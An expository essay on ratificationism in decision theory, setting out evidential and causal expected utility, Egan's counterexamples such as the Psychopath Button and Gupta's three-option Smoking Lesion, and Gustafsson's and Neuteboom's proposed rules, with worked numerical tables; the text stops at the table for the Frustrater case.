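# Johan Gustafsson's Defence of Ratificationism against Andy Egan's Counterexamples

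## Evidential value, causal value and ratifiable choices

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose without knowing what each option would lead to. The standard approach gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it, and each possible state of the world a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An option's worth is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by credence. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about which credences to use as weights, and the two main answers are evidential decision theory and causal decision theory.

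Ratificationism grew out of that disagreement. It is a family of rules that judge whether a choice is rational partly by whether the option still looks best once the agent has decided on it. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan argued that causal decision theory gives wrong advice in a certain class of cases, and that no ratificationist rule can repair it. Johan Gustafsson replied in 2011 with a four-page paper, "A Note in Defence of Ratificationism", proposing a new ratificationist rule. The dispute depends on three notions: evidential value, causal expected utility and ratifiability.

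### Two ways of averaging

Let A be an option, and let K stand for any of the states of the world that the choice cannot affect, such as the contents of a sealed box or the agent's genes. Write u(A, K) for the utility of doing A when K holds. The evidential value of A is

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

and its causal expected utility is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where both sums run over all the states K. P(K) is the agent's present credence in K. P(K | A) is the credence in K given that the agent chooses A, and it equals P(K & A) divided by P(A). So V is the utility the agent expects on learning that she has chosen A, while U is the utility she expects A to bring about. Evidential decision theorists hold that she should choose the option with the highest V, and causal decision theorists the one with the highest U. For Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the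 contrast is between doing your best to improve the world you are in and giving yourself good news about it.

The restriction on K rules out the reasoning of a student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, who thinks studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat passing as a fixed state when studying affects it. David Lewis, one of the founders of the causal theory, avoided this mistake in 1981 by taking each K to be a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what she does. Such a hypothesis could include "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't", but not "I will pass".

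Usually the option with the highest V also has the highest U, but not in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever she chooses, and utility is measured in dollars. Then V is 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. But her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and taking both gets her $1,000 more whatever the box contains. Two-boxing therefore has the higher U by 1,000, however likely she thinks it is that the million is there. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that this is an unusual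 problem in which irrational people do well.

The Smoking Lesion has the same structure without the predictor. In this story smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes cancer, and it also inclines people to smoke. Smoking is worth 10 to the agent and having the lesion costs her 100. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. So

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (10 − 100) + 0.2 × 10 = −70

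V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

and by evidential value she should abstain. Now let p be her present credence that she has the lesion. U(smoke) is 10 − 100p and U(abstain) is −100p. Smoking comes out ahead by 10 whatever p is, since she either has the lesion already or she doesn't, and abstaining will not remove it.

### Jeffrey's maxim

Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). It appealed to him partly because it could be applied without a notion of cause. Newcomb's problem convinced him that the option with the highest V can be the wrong one. In the second edition (1983), he looked for a way to make his theory recommend two-boxing without appealing to causes.

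Jeffrey proposed the maxim of ratifiability: make decisions that you can still endorse on the assumption that you have made them. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes his "romantic" version, "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Rabinowicz (1985) explains the reasoning in *Om ratifikationismen*: a decision is normally as good a sign of the state of the world as the act that follows it. Once the agent in Newcomb's problem has decided to take one box, taking it gives her no further evidence about its contents. So she should suppose that she has made a decision, update her credences on it, and only then compare the acts. Any remaining difference between them should be in what they cause.

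Let dA be the agent's final decision to do A. To test A, Jeffrey compares it with each alternative B using the weights P(K | B & dA). If the act gives no evidence about K beyond what the decision gives, the decision "screens off" the act, and these weights equal P(K | dA). Taking both boxes would then add $1,000 whether we suppose that she has decided on one box, in which case the million is very probably there, or on two, in which case it is probably missing. So two-boxing passes the test and one-boxing fails it.

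This requires a gap between deciding and acting. If deciding on one box and taking one box were the same event, "I take both boxes, having finally decided on one" would be a contradiction with probability zero, and calculating a credence conditional on it would mean dividing by zero. Jeffrey therefore had to assume that an agent can always fail to carry out a final decision and do any of the other acts instead. A stroke or a secretly administered drug might stop her, but changing her mind doesn't count, because then the decision was not final. Rabinowicz thinks this is a lot to assume. He questions whether he could make a final decision to stay at home for the evening and then, without changing his mind, go to the cinema.

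A slip between decision and act can also be evidence about the world. Bas van Fraassen raised this with Jeffrey using a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. Each serves one year if both stay silent and four if both confess; if only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing is better for each whatever the other does, and Jeffrey wanted it to be the ratifiable choice. But suppose that whatever would keep me silent after I had decided to confess would probably keep the other prisoner silent too. Then, if I have decided to confess, I can expect about one year if I stay silent after all and about four if I confess. So confessing is no longer ratifiable, and by the same reasoning silence is. According to Sobel, this turned Jeffrey against ratificationism as he was finishing the second edition. Sobel himself finds the variant far-fetched, since a stroke that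 kept one prisoner from confessing would not also strike the other, but he thinks the bare possibility of such a case is enough to refute the maxim as a general rule.

Accounts of the maxim also differ on whether ratifiability is enough to make an act choiceworthy. In the passage that Sobel quotes, the choiceworthy acts are exactly the ratifiable ones. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes a two-stage procedure in which the agent rules out the unratifiable acts and then maximises expected utility among the rest. When more than one act is ratifiable, the first account makes them all choiceworthy, while the second selects only those with the highest expected utility.

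### Skyrms's definition

The gap turns out to be dispensable. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, starts from the causal expected utility that an option B would have if the agent updated her credences on the proposition that she does A:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K)

An option A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B. The test does not require a credence in doing B after deciding on A, because the supposition of A fixes how likely the states are, and only the payoffs depend on B. Since U(A | A) is the same sum as V(A), the test can also be written V(A) ≥ U(B | A). This compares the evidential value of A with the causal expected utility of each alternative, calculated on the supposition that the agent will choose A.

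In the Smoking Lesion the sums are these:

| Supposed choice | Credence in the lesion | U of smoking | U of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.8 | −70 | −80 |
| Abstain | 0.2 | −10 | −20 |

Smoking is better by 10 in both rows, so smoking is ratifiable and abstaining is not. In Newcomb's problem with the 90% predictor, if the agent supposes that she takes one box, the causal value of one-boxing is 900,000 and that of two-boxing is 901,000. If she supposes that she takes both, the values are 100,000 and 101,000, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable option. Both results follow from dominance, since an option that does better than every rival in every state does better whatever the agent's credences are, including those she has on supposing a particular choice.

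Skyrms's definition has a drawback for Jeffrey, because applying it requires a causal judgement about which states lie beyond the agent's influence. Skyrms himself notes that once you have made this judgement, you can find the choiceworthy option more simply by maximising U.

Ratifiability also doesn't always lead to the option with the highest U when no option dominates. In Sobel's Popcorn Problem, a man in a cinema is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that a subliminal message flashes on the screen if and only if there is popcorn, and that he will go for some if and only if the message works on him. Going would therefore be strong evidence of popcorn. Staying has the higher causal expected utility, because he thinks the trip would almost certainly be wasted. But both options pass Skyrms's test for ratifiability, because supposing he goes, there is probably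 popcorn and going is best, and supposing he stays, there is probably none and staying is best. If he then breaks the tie by evidential value, he goes. Sobel uses Jeffrey's version and adds the plausible assumption that a man who slips, and goes after finally deciding not to, has probably seen the message. Going is then the only ratifiable option.

### Rabinowicz's case against the requirement

Rabinowicz describes a case in which ratifiability and causal expected utility directly conflict. X and Y are trying to meet but cannot communicate. Each has come to a fork and can go left, straight on or right. They will meet if both go straight on, or if one goes left and the other right. The straight road has a heavy toll, and the left road is a little more comfortable than the right. For X, meeting is worth 1.1 by the left road, 1 by the right and 0.5 by the straight road; missing Y is worth 0.1,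 0 and −0.5 respectively. The two are psychological twins and have nearly always made the same choice in such situations, usually left. So X thinks that Y will probably go left, and he also takes whatever he himself decides as strong evidence that Y is deciding the same.

Rabinowicz gives only lower bounds for X's credences. Suppose, within those bounds, that X's present credences are 0.7 that Y takes the left road, 0.1 that Y goes straight and 0.2 that Y takes the right road. Suppose also that, on the supposition that he himself decides on a given road, X's credence is 0.9 that Y takes the same road and 0.05 for each of the other two.

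| X's option | U now | U supposing left | U supposing straight | U supposing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Straight | −0.4 | −0.45 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Going right has the highest U. Going straight is the only ratifiable option, and on X's present credences it is the worst of the three: he would pay the toll with a 90% chance of missing his friend. If ratifiability is a necessary condition of rational choice, he must do it anyway. (Rabinowicz asks only that X's credence in Y's going left be above 0.5, which is slightly too low. With 0.51 for left and 0.49 for right, X does better to go left himself. Anything above 0.55 is safe.)

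Rabinowicz considers two replies on Jeffrey's behalf. One is that the situation is symmetrical, so if both men maximise U, they both go right and miss each other, when they could have met on the toll road. He answers that ratificationists can't consistently object to this, since two ratificationists in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma both confess and do worse than if they had both stayed silent.

The other reply is harder to answer. Once X has decided to go right, he will believe, with good reason, that Y is going right too, and his own decision will look like a mistake. Rabinowicz answers that X now thinks Y is going left and knows that his own decision cannot change that. X therefore regards the belief he would have after deciding as justified but false, and has no reason to act on it. This seems right if X asks what would be the case *were* he to decide on the right-hand road, but wrong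 if he asks what is probably the case *given* that he does, since his credence that Y goes right, given that decision, is 0.9. The defender of ratifiability can say that X should ask the second question, because his decision is evidence about what Y does and he will have that evidence before he takes a step.

A defender can also question X's credence of 0.7. With the figures above, X can have that credence only if he expects, with a probability of about 0.76, to go left himself, and he could not go on expecting that if he knew he was going to maximise U. Skyrms proves more generally that an agent who is sure she will maximise expected utility on whatever she learns, and who knows what she would then choose, is already sure that she will choose a ratifiable option. For X that option is the toll road, which also has the highest U once he is sure of taking it. So Rabinowicz needs an X who does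 not foresee his own choice. This limits the example but does not refute it, because many sensible people don't know in advance what they will do, and Skyrms warns that such assumptions of self-knowledge are stronger than they look. In some problems no option is ratifiable, so nobody could satisfy those assumptions.

Skyrms also shows, in the defender's favour, that if the chosen option stays ratifiable up to the moment of action, and the agent's conditional credences change smoothly on the way, then it has the highest U by the credences she holds when she acts. Ratifiable choices therefore leave no immediate regret. The result doesn't show that an agent should choose an option for that reason, a point Rabinowicz went on to press. In 1985 he still thought that stability, his word for a closely related property, gave an agent some reason to choose an option. By *Ratifiability and stability*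 (1988) he had concluded that it gives no reason for or against. Rabinowicz (1989), in *Stable and Retrievable Options*, calls taking stability into account a form of "wishful acting", and adds that it violates a principle of indifference, on which two acts that lead to the same outcome in every state are equally choiceworthy. To illustrate the violation, suppose that the toll road has two lanes with the same toll and destination, and that X takes his choosing the north lane as a sign that Y is going straight on but his choosing the south lane as no sign of anything. Only the north lane is ratifiable, though it makes no difference to X which lane he walks in.

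John Cantwell's *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* offers a remaining reason to care about ratifiability, based on the nature of intentions. To decide is to form an intention, and an agent will have trouble keeping that intention if she sees her option as inferior as soon as she has settled on it. But this is a difficulty in carrying out an unratifiable choice, and it may be worth accepting if the ratifiable alternative is bad enough.

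The only ratifiable option can be very bad. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his 2014 blog post *Back to ratificationism?*, gives a version of an objection that Skyrms raised in 1984. An agent may open a black box, a white box or neither. If a perfect predictor foresaw black, there is $2 in the black box and $1,000,000 in the white; if he foresaw white, there is $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black. If he foresaw neither, both boxes are empty, and leaving them shut pays one cent. Whichever box she supposes she will open, the other looks better. Opening neither is therefore the only ratifiable option, yet opening either box is certain to pay at least a dollar. This case is worse for the ratifiability requirement than the two travellers, because opening neither also has the lowest evidential value, so a critic doesn't have to side with U against V.

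Schwarz answers by widening the list of options. If remaining undecided between the boxes counts as an option, it is ratifiable too, and it is worth far more than a cent. William Harper had already defended ratifiability within causal decision theory by adding mixed strategies, choices that leave the act to chance, as Paul Weirich reported in *Decisions in dynamic settings* (1986). The defence works only where mixing is available and carries little penalty. Skyrms points out that a predictor might foresee that the agent will randomise, or even the result. Schwarz admits that he has no settled answer for an agent who would be severely punished for staying undecided.

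## Egan's cases and his argument against every ratificationist rule

The standard argument against evidential decision theory is that a correct theory of rational choice never recommends an irrational act, but evidential decision theory recommends abstaining in the Smoking Lesion, which is irrational. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) made the same kind of argument against causal decision theory. He had been converted to that theory himself, and he admitted that he had no replacement for it. The version published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007 also included his argument against the ratificationist repairs.

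### The Psychopath Button

Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them. But he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Should he press it?

Egan, who owed the case to David Braddon-Mitchell, attaches no numbers to it. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, makes pressing worth 10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and makes refraining worth 0 either way. To these payoffs we can add some illustrative credences. Suppose Paul's present credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, and that it would be 0.95 given that he presses and 0.02 given that he refrains. Then

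U(press) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5

V(press) = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85

Refraining scores 0 on both measures. Paul should therefore press according to causal decision theory, and refrain according to evidential decision theory. Egan thinks it is obvious that Paul should refrain.

Paul either is or isn't a psychopath already, just as the smoker already has the lesion or doesn't. Pressing the button wouldn't change that, so causal decision theory leaves his credence that he is a psychopath at 0.05 when it evaluates pressing. The two cases differ in their payoffs. Smoking is better with or without the lesion, so a smoker who concludes that she probably has the lesion has had bad news but has no reason to wish she had abstained. Which act is better for Paul depends on whether he is a psychopath, and pressing is strong evidence that he is, so if he presses, he should think it 95% likely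 that he has just killed himself.

To explain the verdict, Egan offers the general principle that, in a choice between two options, it is irrational to take the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He adds in a note that a small chance of something very good can justify an exception. The principle is of limited help because its verdict depends on which credences the expectation uses. By his present credences, Paul expects pressing to turn out better. The principle condemns pressing only if we use his credences given that he presses. But if we likewise use his credences given that he refrains, it also condemns refraining, since he is then 98% confident that pressing would have rid the world of psychopaths and left him alive. On average, he does worse than he could have by 85 given that he presses, but by only 8 given that he refrains. The judgement that Paul should refrain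 seems to depend on this difference, which Egan's principle doesn't take into account.

Wedgwood gives a more general reason for using the credences Paul would have on choosing. My evidence might make it almost certain that the sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" is true, yet it would be irrational for me to believe it, since it would be false if I did. Wedgwood concludes that we should base belief in a proposition on its probability given that we believe it, and that choice works in a similar way. A causal decision theorist can resist the comparison, because believing the sentence about the rain makes it false, whereas pressing the button has no effect on whether Paul is a psychopath.

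Egan's other main case, the Murder Lesion, does come with payoffs. Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Shooting and hitting is worth 10 to her, shooting and missing −10, and not shooting 0. She has practised, the gun is accurate and Alfred is large and slow, so she thinks she would probably hit him. But she also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment. Egan requires only that her credence that she would hit be above 0.5 now and below 0.5 given that she shoots. If we make these credences 0.8 and 0.2, the causal expected utility of shooting is 6 and its evidential value is −6. (Egan says in a note that Mary must also think it less than 50% likely that she will shoot. That is too strong. If she is 60% likely to shoot, and her credence that she would hit is 0.4 given that she does and 0.9 given that she doesn't,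 her overall credence that she would hit is 0.6.)

Some people told Egan that they did not clearly find shooting irrational. He reports that "pretty much everyone" shared his reaction to the Psychopath Button, and he relies on that case because one counterexample is enough. His report is an impression from conversations and talks, and it is the only evidence for the argument's central premise.

He also describes stranger cases. A time traveller wants to save a document lost when the library of Alexandria burned. She could smuggle it out beforehand or try to prevent the fire. Given her equipment and accomplices, she is confident that she would prevent the fire if she tried. But she knows that the fire happened and that the past has only one course, so she knows that any attempt will fail. In another case, an infallible oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you. Egan says you should get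 vaccinated, wear thick clothes and leave the neighbours' dogs alone. He thinks causal decision theory goes wrong here for the same reason as before, because it ignores what the agent knows about how her attempt would end. These examples are starker than Paul's but probably worse evidence against the theory, because it is hard to say what the agent should believe about her own powers when she knows in advance that she will fail.

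Paul's present credence that he is a psychopath must also be an average of 0.95 (his credence if he presses) and 0.02 (his credence if he doesn't), weighted by how likely he thinks he is to press. For the average to be 0.05, he must think he is only about 3% likely to press. With Wedgwood's payoffs, pressing has the higher causal expected utility only if Paul's present credence is below 0.1. Given the same conditional credences, that means he must think he is less than about 9% likely to press. So the counterexample works only if Paul does not expect to follow causal decision theory's advice.

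The case also requires that Paul have limited insight into his own mind. *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), a blog post about Egan's paper, points out that an agent with perfect introspection could examine the beliefs and desires that lead psychopaths to press. He would then already have all the evidence his decision could give him, so his credence that he is a psychopath would stay the same whichever way he decided. The post answers that a general theory of decision should also cover people with blind spots, which seems fair, since most people have some. Wedgwood, who takes the point from Egan, adds that the case requires nothing impossible, since it is enough that Paul could reasonably be confident, for whatever reason, that he is a psychopath if he presses.

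### What ratifiability can repair

Adding a ratifiability requirement to causal decision theory was a popular response to cases of this sort in the early 1980s, according to Schwarz. The bare form of the rule says that an option is rational if and only if it is ratifiable and no other ratifiable option has a higher U. Testing each of Paul's options on the supposition that he chooses it gives these sums:

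| Supposed choice | Credence that he is a psychopath | U of pressing | U of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.95 | −85 | 0 |
| Refrain | 0.02 | 8 | 0 |

If he supposes that he presses, refraining is better by 85, but if he supposes that he refrains, pressing is better by 8. This is decision instability, where, as Schwarz puts it, the more you lean towards either option, the more you should lean towards the other. Neither option is ratifiable, so the bare rule endorses neither.

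Egan holds that a correct theory has to endorse the rational act as well as withhold approval from irrational ones, and refraining is plainly the rational act here. The bare rule fails this test, though a defender could say it at least improves on causal decision theory, which recommends an act that would probably kill Paul. Wedgwood agrees that the case is not a paradox in which every choice is irrational. Paul must also either press or not press, and by the bare rule he is equally irrational whether he runs a 95% risk of death or gives up a benefit worth 10.

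The natural remedy is to say what an agent should do when no option is ratifiable. Egan considers a rule called lexical ratificationism, which ranks every ratifiable option above every unratifiable one, however much their evidential values differ, and then ranks the options within each group by evidential value. The name is an analogy with dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.

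Lexical ratificationism does well on all the cases so far. In the Smoking Lesion and Newcomb's problem, it recommends smoking and taking both boxes, which are the only ratifiable options. Paul has no ratifiable option, so the rule compares evidential values and recommends refraining, which has a value of 0, over pressing the button, which has a value of −85. Mary may have no ratifiable option either. Given that she shoots, shooting has a causal expected utility of −6, and she would do better not to. If her credence that she would hit is 0.9 given that she doesn't shoot, then shooting is worth 8 on that supposition, so not shooting is also unratifiable. The rule then compares evidential values and recommends not shooting Alfred. It therefore agrees with the causal theory in the first two cases and with the evidential theory in the last two, which is where each theory seemed right.

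A small change to Newcomb's problem shows a drawback of relying on evidential value. Suppose the predictor is perfect and foresees which hand the agent will use if she takes both boxes. If he foresees her using one hand, he offers her an extra dollar for taking both boxes with the other. If he foresees her taking one box, he offers no extra dollar. Neither way of taking both boxes is ratifiable, because using the other hand would have earned a dollar more. Taking one box is not ratifiable either, since taking both would add $1,000. Lexical ratificationism therefore ranks the options by evidential value and recommends one-boxing, which pays at least $1,000 less than two-boxing whatever the predictor has foreseen. Anyone who turned to ratifiability to defend two-boxing should find it odd that a one-dollar prize can change the recommendation to one-boxing.

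### Gupta's three options

Egan's own objection comes from Anil Gupta. In the Three-Option Smoking Lesion, an agent can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of how various lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would tend to be better off smoking cigarettes, and cigarette smokers would tend to be better off smoking cigars, but both groups would tend to be worse off if they gave up smoking. Non-smokers tend to be best off as they are.

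Egan describes the case in words like these. The following figures are an illustration:

| Supposed choice | U of cigars | U of cigarettes | U of not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigars | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Cigarettes | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Not smoking | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The evidential values, which lie on the table's diagonal, are 9 each for cigars and cigarettes and 1 for not smoking. If the agent supposes that she smokes either cigars or cigarettes, the other looks better by 1. Not smoking is the only ratifiable option, so lexical ratificationism recommends it regardless of the evidential values.

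Egan finds this plainly irrational. An agent who is inclined to smoke cigars may have some reason to try cigarettes instead, and vice versa, but neither inclination gives the agent any reason to give up smoking. With the figures above, switching gains 1 and giving up loses 9. Cigars fail the test of ratifiability only because cigarettes would be slightly better on the supposition that the agent chooses cigars. Under the lexical rule, that failure counts as a reason to prefer not smoking, even though not smoking is far worse than cigars on the same supposition.

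The strength of the objection depends on the numbers chosen. Egan compares what each kind of person would get from each option, but he doesn't say whether smokers are better off than non-smokers. If not smoking were worth 20 to non-smokers, it would be ratifiable and have the highest evidential value, and it would be hard to call the lexical rule's advice absurd. The objection is much stronger with a value of 1, because the rule then recommends the option with by far the lowest evidential value.

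Causal decision theory would probably recommend smoking too. We can treat the table's three rows as possible constitutions of an agent who isn't sure which one she has. Unless she is more than about 90% confident that she has the non-smoker's constitution, cigars or cigarettes will have a higher U than not smoking.

But an agent who accepts lexical ratificationism, and knows what it recommends, will be that confident. *Problems for Decision Theories* defends the rule on this basis. The evidence about the agent's constitution has to come from her final decision, not her first inclinations. Otherwise, someone who noticed that she was drawn to cigars could simply smoke cigarettes. So if she decides not to smoke because of lexical ratificationism, her decision is strong evidence that not smoking is best for her, and her earlier liking for cigars is no evidence against it. She gets only 1, but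 on her evidence she probably could not have got more.

The post also reports Egan's reply that a theory of rational choice should tell us when other people have chosen badly, as well as help us choose for ourselves. Someone who has chosen cigars probably has a constitution for which not smoking would be harmful, so Egan thinks it would be bizarre to tell him that he ought to have been a non-smoker. The post responds that in cases like this we can't advise another person until we have seen what he decided, and that in the meantime lexical ratificationism correctly guides the person who is still deciding.

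That response leaves most of the objection unanswered. The defence shows that an agent who decides not to smoke will have no cause to regret it, which is just what it means for that option to be ratifiable. Lexical ratificationism makes the stronger claim that smoking would be irrational. Yet an agent who decides on cigars can say that she expects 9, that not smoking would probably have got her nothing, and that her only regret is over a difference of 1. An agent who is still deciding can foresee all of this about each option. It is hard to see why avoiding such a small regret should settle whether she should smoke, when it plainly doesn't settle whether Paul should press.

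Egan stated his earlier principle for choices between two options, and Gupta's case is a good reason not to extend it to three. If the agent supposes that she smokes cigars, she expects cigarettes to bring about a better outcome, and if she supposes that she smokes cigarettes, she expects the same of cigars. A rule against choosing any option that she expects to do worse than some alternative, supposing she chooses it, would forbid both and leave only the option that Egan calls irrational.

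### "Every form of ratificationism"

Gupta's case is a counterexample to one rule, but Egan draws a wider conclusion from it. He holds that no ratificationist account can get such cases right, and that they refute "every form of ratificationism". Spelled out, the argument has these premises:

1. Not smoking is the only ratifiable option in the Three-Option Smoking Lesion.
2. Not smoking is irrational there.
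3. Any ratificationist rule must prefer a lone ratifiable option to the unratifiable alternatives.

If all three are true, every ratificationist rule recommends something irrational. The first follows from the definition of ratifiability, and the intuition about giving up smoking supports the second. The conclusion about every ratificationist rule depends on the assumption about what such a rule must do when only one option is ratifiable.

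Egan understandably takes that assumption for granted, since the bare rule and lexical ratificationism both satisfy it and differ only in what they recommend when no option is ratifiable. The lexical rule would still recommend not smoking if causal expected utility, or some quite different measure, replaced evidential value. But ratificationism in the broad sense holds only that ratifiability is part of what makes a choice rational, which allows a rule on which an unratifiable option can sometimes beat the only ratifiable one. A defender could also keep the assumption and change the test for ratifiability, so that being slightly worse than cigarettes no longer disqualifies cigars.

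Rejecting the assumption does not by itself supply a workable rule. Suppose we rank options by evidential value but give every ratifiable option a fixed bonus. In the Smoking Lesion, smoking has an evidential value of −70 and abstaining −20, so smoking ranks higher only if the bonus is more than 50. In Gupta's case, not smoking has an evidential value of 1 and each kind of smoking 9, so not smoking ranks lower only if the bonus is less than 8. No fixed bonus meets both conditions, assuming that a unit of utility is worth the same in the two cases. Gustafsson rejects Egan's general conclusion, so he needs a rule that recommends smoking in both cases.

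## Gustafsson's new rule, tested on the cases

Gustafsson's reply, published in *Erkenntnis*, is also the first of five essays in his doctoral thesis, *Preference and Choice* (2011). In the abstract, he claims that his new version of ratificationism gives the right recommendations in the Smoking Lesion, the Psychopath Button and the Three-Option Smoking Lesion. He says this gives it an advantage over evidential decision theory, causal decision theory and "standard ratificationist evidential decision theory", by which he presumably means lexical ratificationism. The abstract does not state the new rule.

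Gustafsson evidently agrees with Egan that giving up smoking is the wrong choice in the three-option case, so he must either change the test for ratifiability or let an unratifiable option beat the only ratifiable one. The abstract is compatible with either change, and with ranking options by V or by U.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) count Gustafsson's paper among attempts to patch causal decision theory by letting the agent reconsider partway through a decision. But Gustafsson's comparison with the "standard" evidential version suggests that his rule is a non-standard evidential one. Soares and Fallenstein judge the results of these attempts largely unsatisfactory, citing Egan and Wedgwood. Egan's paper can't support that verdict on Gustafsson's rule, because it came out four years before Gustafsson's.

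### A rule that handles all three cases

Egan's challenge can be met whatever the wording of Gustafsson's rule. The closed-set rule described here was made up to illustrate this and is not meant to reconstruct his.

If we suppose that the agent chooses a given option, one or more options, possibly including that one, will have the highest causal expected utility. We draw an arrow from the supposed option to each of these. A set of options is closed if it has at least one member and no arrow leads out of it. A closed set is minimal if it contains no smaller closed set. Under the closed-set rule, the agent shortlists the members of all the minimal closed sets and chooses the shortlisted option with the highest V.

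An option that is strictly best on the supposition that the agent chooses it has a single arrow, which points back to itself, so it forms a minimal closed set on its own. A loop of unratifiable options can also form one. With the figures used earlier for Egan's cases, the rule works out as follows:

| Case | Arrows | Minimal closed sets | V of the shortlisted options | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
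| Smoking Lesion | Smoke → smoke; abstain → smoke | {smoke} | −70 | Smoke |
| Psychopath Button | Press → refrain; refrain → press | {press, refrain} | −85 and 0 | Refrain |
| Three-Option Smoking Lesion | Cigars → cigarettes; cigarettes → cigars; not smoking → not smoking | {cigars, cigarettes} and {not smoking} | 9, 9 and 1 | Cigars or cigarettes |

The closed-set rule drops Egan's assumption that a lone ratifiable option must win. In Gupta's case, not smoking is still the only ratifiable option by the usual test. But this only puts it on the shortlist, and cigars and cigarettes are on the shortlist too because each leads only to the other. If not smoking were worth 20 instead of 1, the rule would recommend it, which seems right. Ratifiability still affects the outcome, since it keeps not smoking off the shortlist in the Smoking Lesion, though a critic might complain that the rule stretches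 the word "ratificationism".

The rule also never recommends an option that some alternative beats in every state. Such an option is not the best on any supposition, so no arrow points to it, and any closed set that includes it would still be closed without it. The rule therefore avoids one-boxing in the variant of Newcomb's problem with an extra dollar for using the other hand, where lexical ratificationism recommends it. Taking both boxes with the left hand and taking them with the right have arrows to each other. One-boxing has an arrow to each of these options, but neither has an arrow to one-boxing. The agent therefore takes both boxes, with either hand.

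### Arntzenius's boxes and Neuteboom's two-order rule

Gustafsson's paper also contains a case that he credits to Frank Arntzenius. Nora Neuteboom, who proposed a different ratificationist rule in 2014, retells it as a counterexample to lexical ratificationism. In her version there are three boxes, A, B and C, but Paul may take only A or B. A perfect predictor of his choice has filled the boxes. If the predictor expected him to take A, there are 2 euros in A and 1 in B. If the predictor expected him to take B, there are 4 euros in A and 3 in B. C is empty in both cases. Neuteboom thinks Paul should take B, because he will then get 3 euros instead of 2. The lexical rule recommends A, because it is the only ratifiable option.

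With these payoffs, however, the case is Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. A holds a euro more than B whatever the predictor predicted, and taking B is only a sign that he put more in both. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should therefore take A, and has no reason here to give up the lexical rule. Arntzenius's original may well have been different. Box C makes no difference in Neuteboom's version, and she doesn't say what the boxes contain if the predictor predicts C, which a real three-way choice would require. If B held more than A in that case, A would no longer be better in every state, and someone could prefer B without reasoning like a one-boxer.

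Neuteboom's two-order rule keeps the usual test for ratifiability, which she calls first-order, and adds a more lenient one. An option A is second-order ratifiable if and only if there is no first-order ratifiable alternative B such that

U(B | B) > U(A | A)

Among the options that pass either test, the agent should choose the one with the highest V. If none passes, she should choose the one with the highest V overall.

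However, U(A | A) equals V(A), so an option fails the lenient test exactly when some first-order ratifiable alternative has a higher V. The option with the highest V always passes, and the rule then selects it. The two-order rule therefore agrees with evidential decision theory in every decision problem, and its fallback clause never applies. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher V, so it counts as second-order ratifiable and the rule recommends it. The rule also recommends abstaining in the Smoking Lesion. Neuteboom tests the rule on Gupta's case, the Psychopath Button and the boxes, but evidential decision theory already gives the answers she wants in all three.

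A small change to Neuteboom's definition gives a better rule. When she applies her test to Gupta's case, she compares smoking with not smoking on the supposition that Paul smokes. That comparison uses U(B | A), where her definition has U(B | B). If we change the definition to match, an option fails only if a first-order ratifiable alternative looks better on the supposition that the agent chooses the option being tested. One-boxing and abstaining now fail. Cigars and cigarettes pass, since not smoking looks worse on the supposition that Paul smokes. In the Psychopath Button, both of Paul's options pass because neither has a first-order ratifiable alternative, and he refrains because refraining has the higher V.

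The revised rule gets all of Egan's cases right, though it recommends A in the box case, where Neuteboom wanted B. It still fails in the Newcomb variant with the extra dollar. No option there is first-order ratifiable, so every option passes the lenient test, and the rule selects one-boxing because it has the highest V.

### The Frustrater

The closed-set rule has a serious failing of its own, which shows up in a case that Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, call the Frustrater. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them. If a reliable predictor foresaw her taking one of the boxes, he put the whole $100 in the other. If he foresaw her taking the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Treating him as perfect gives these sums:

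| Supposed choice | U of box A | U of box B | U of the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Box B | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Envelope | 50 | 50 | 40 |

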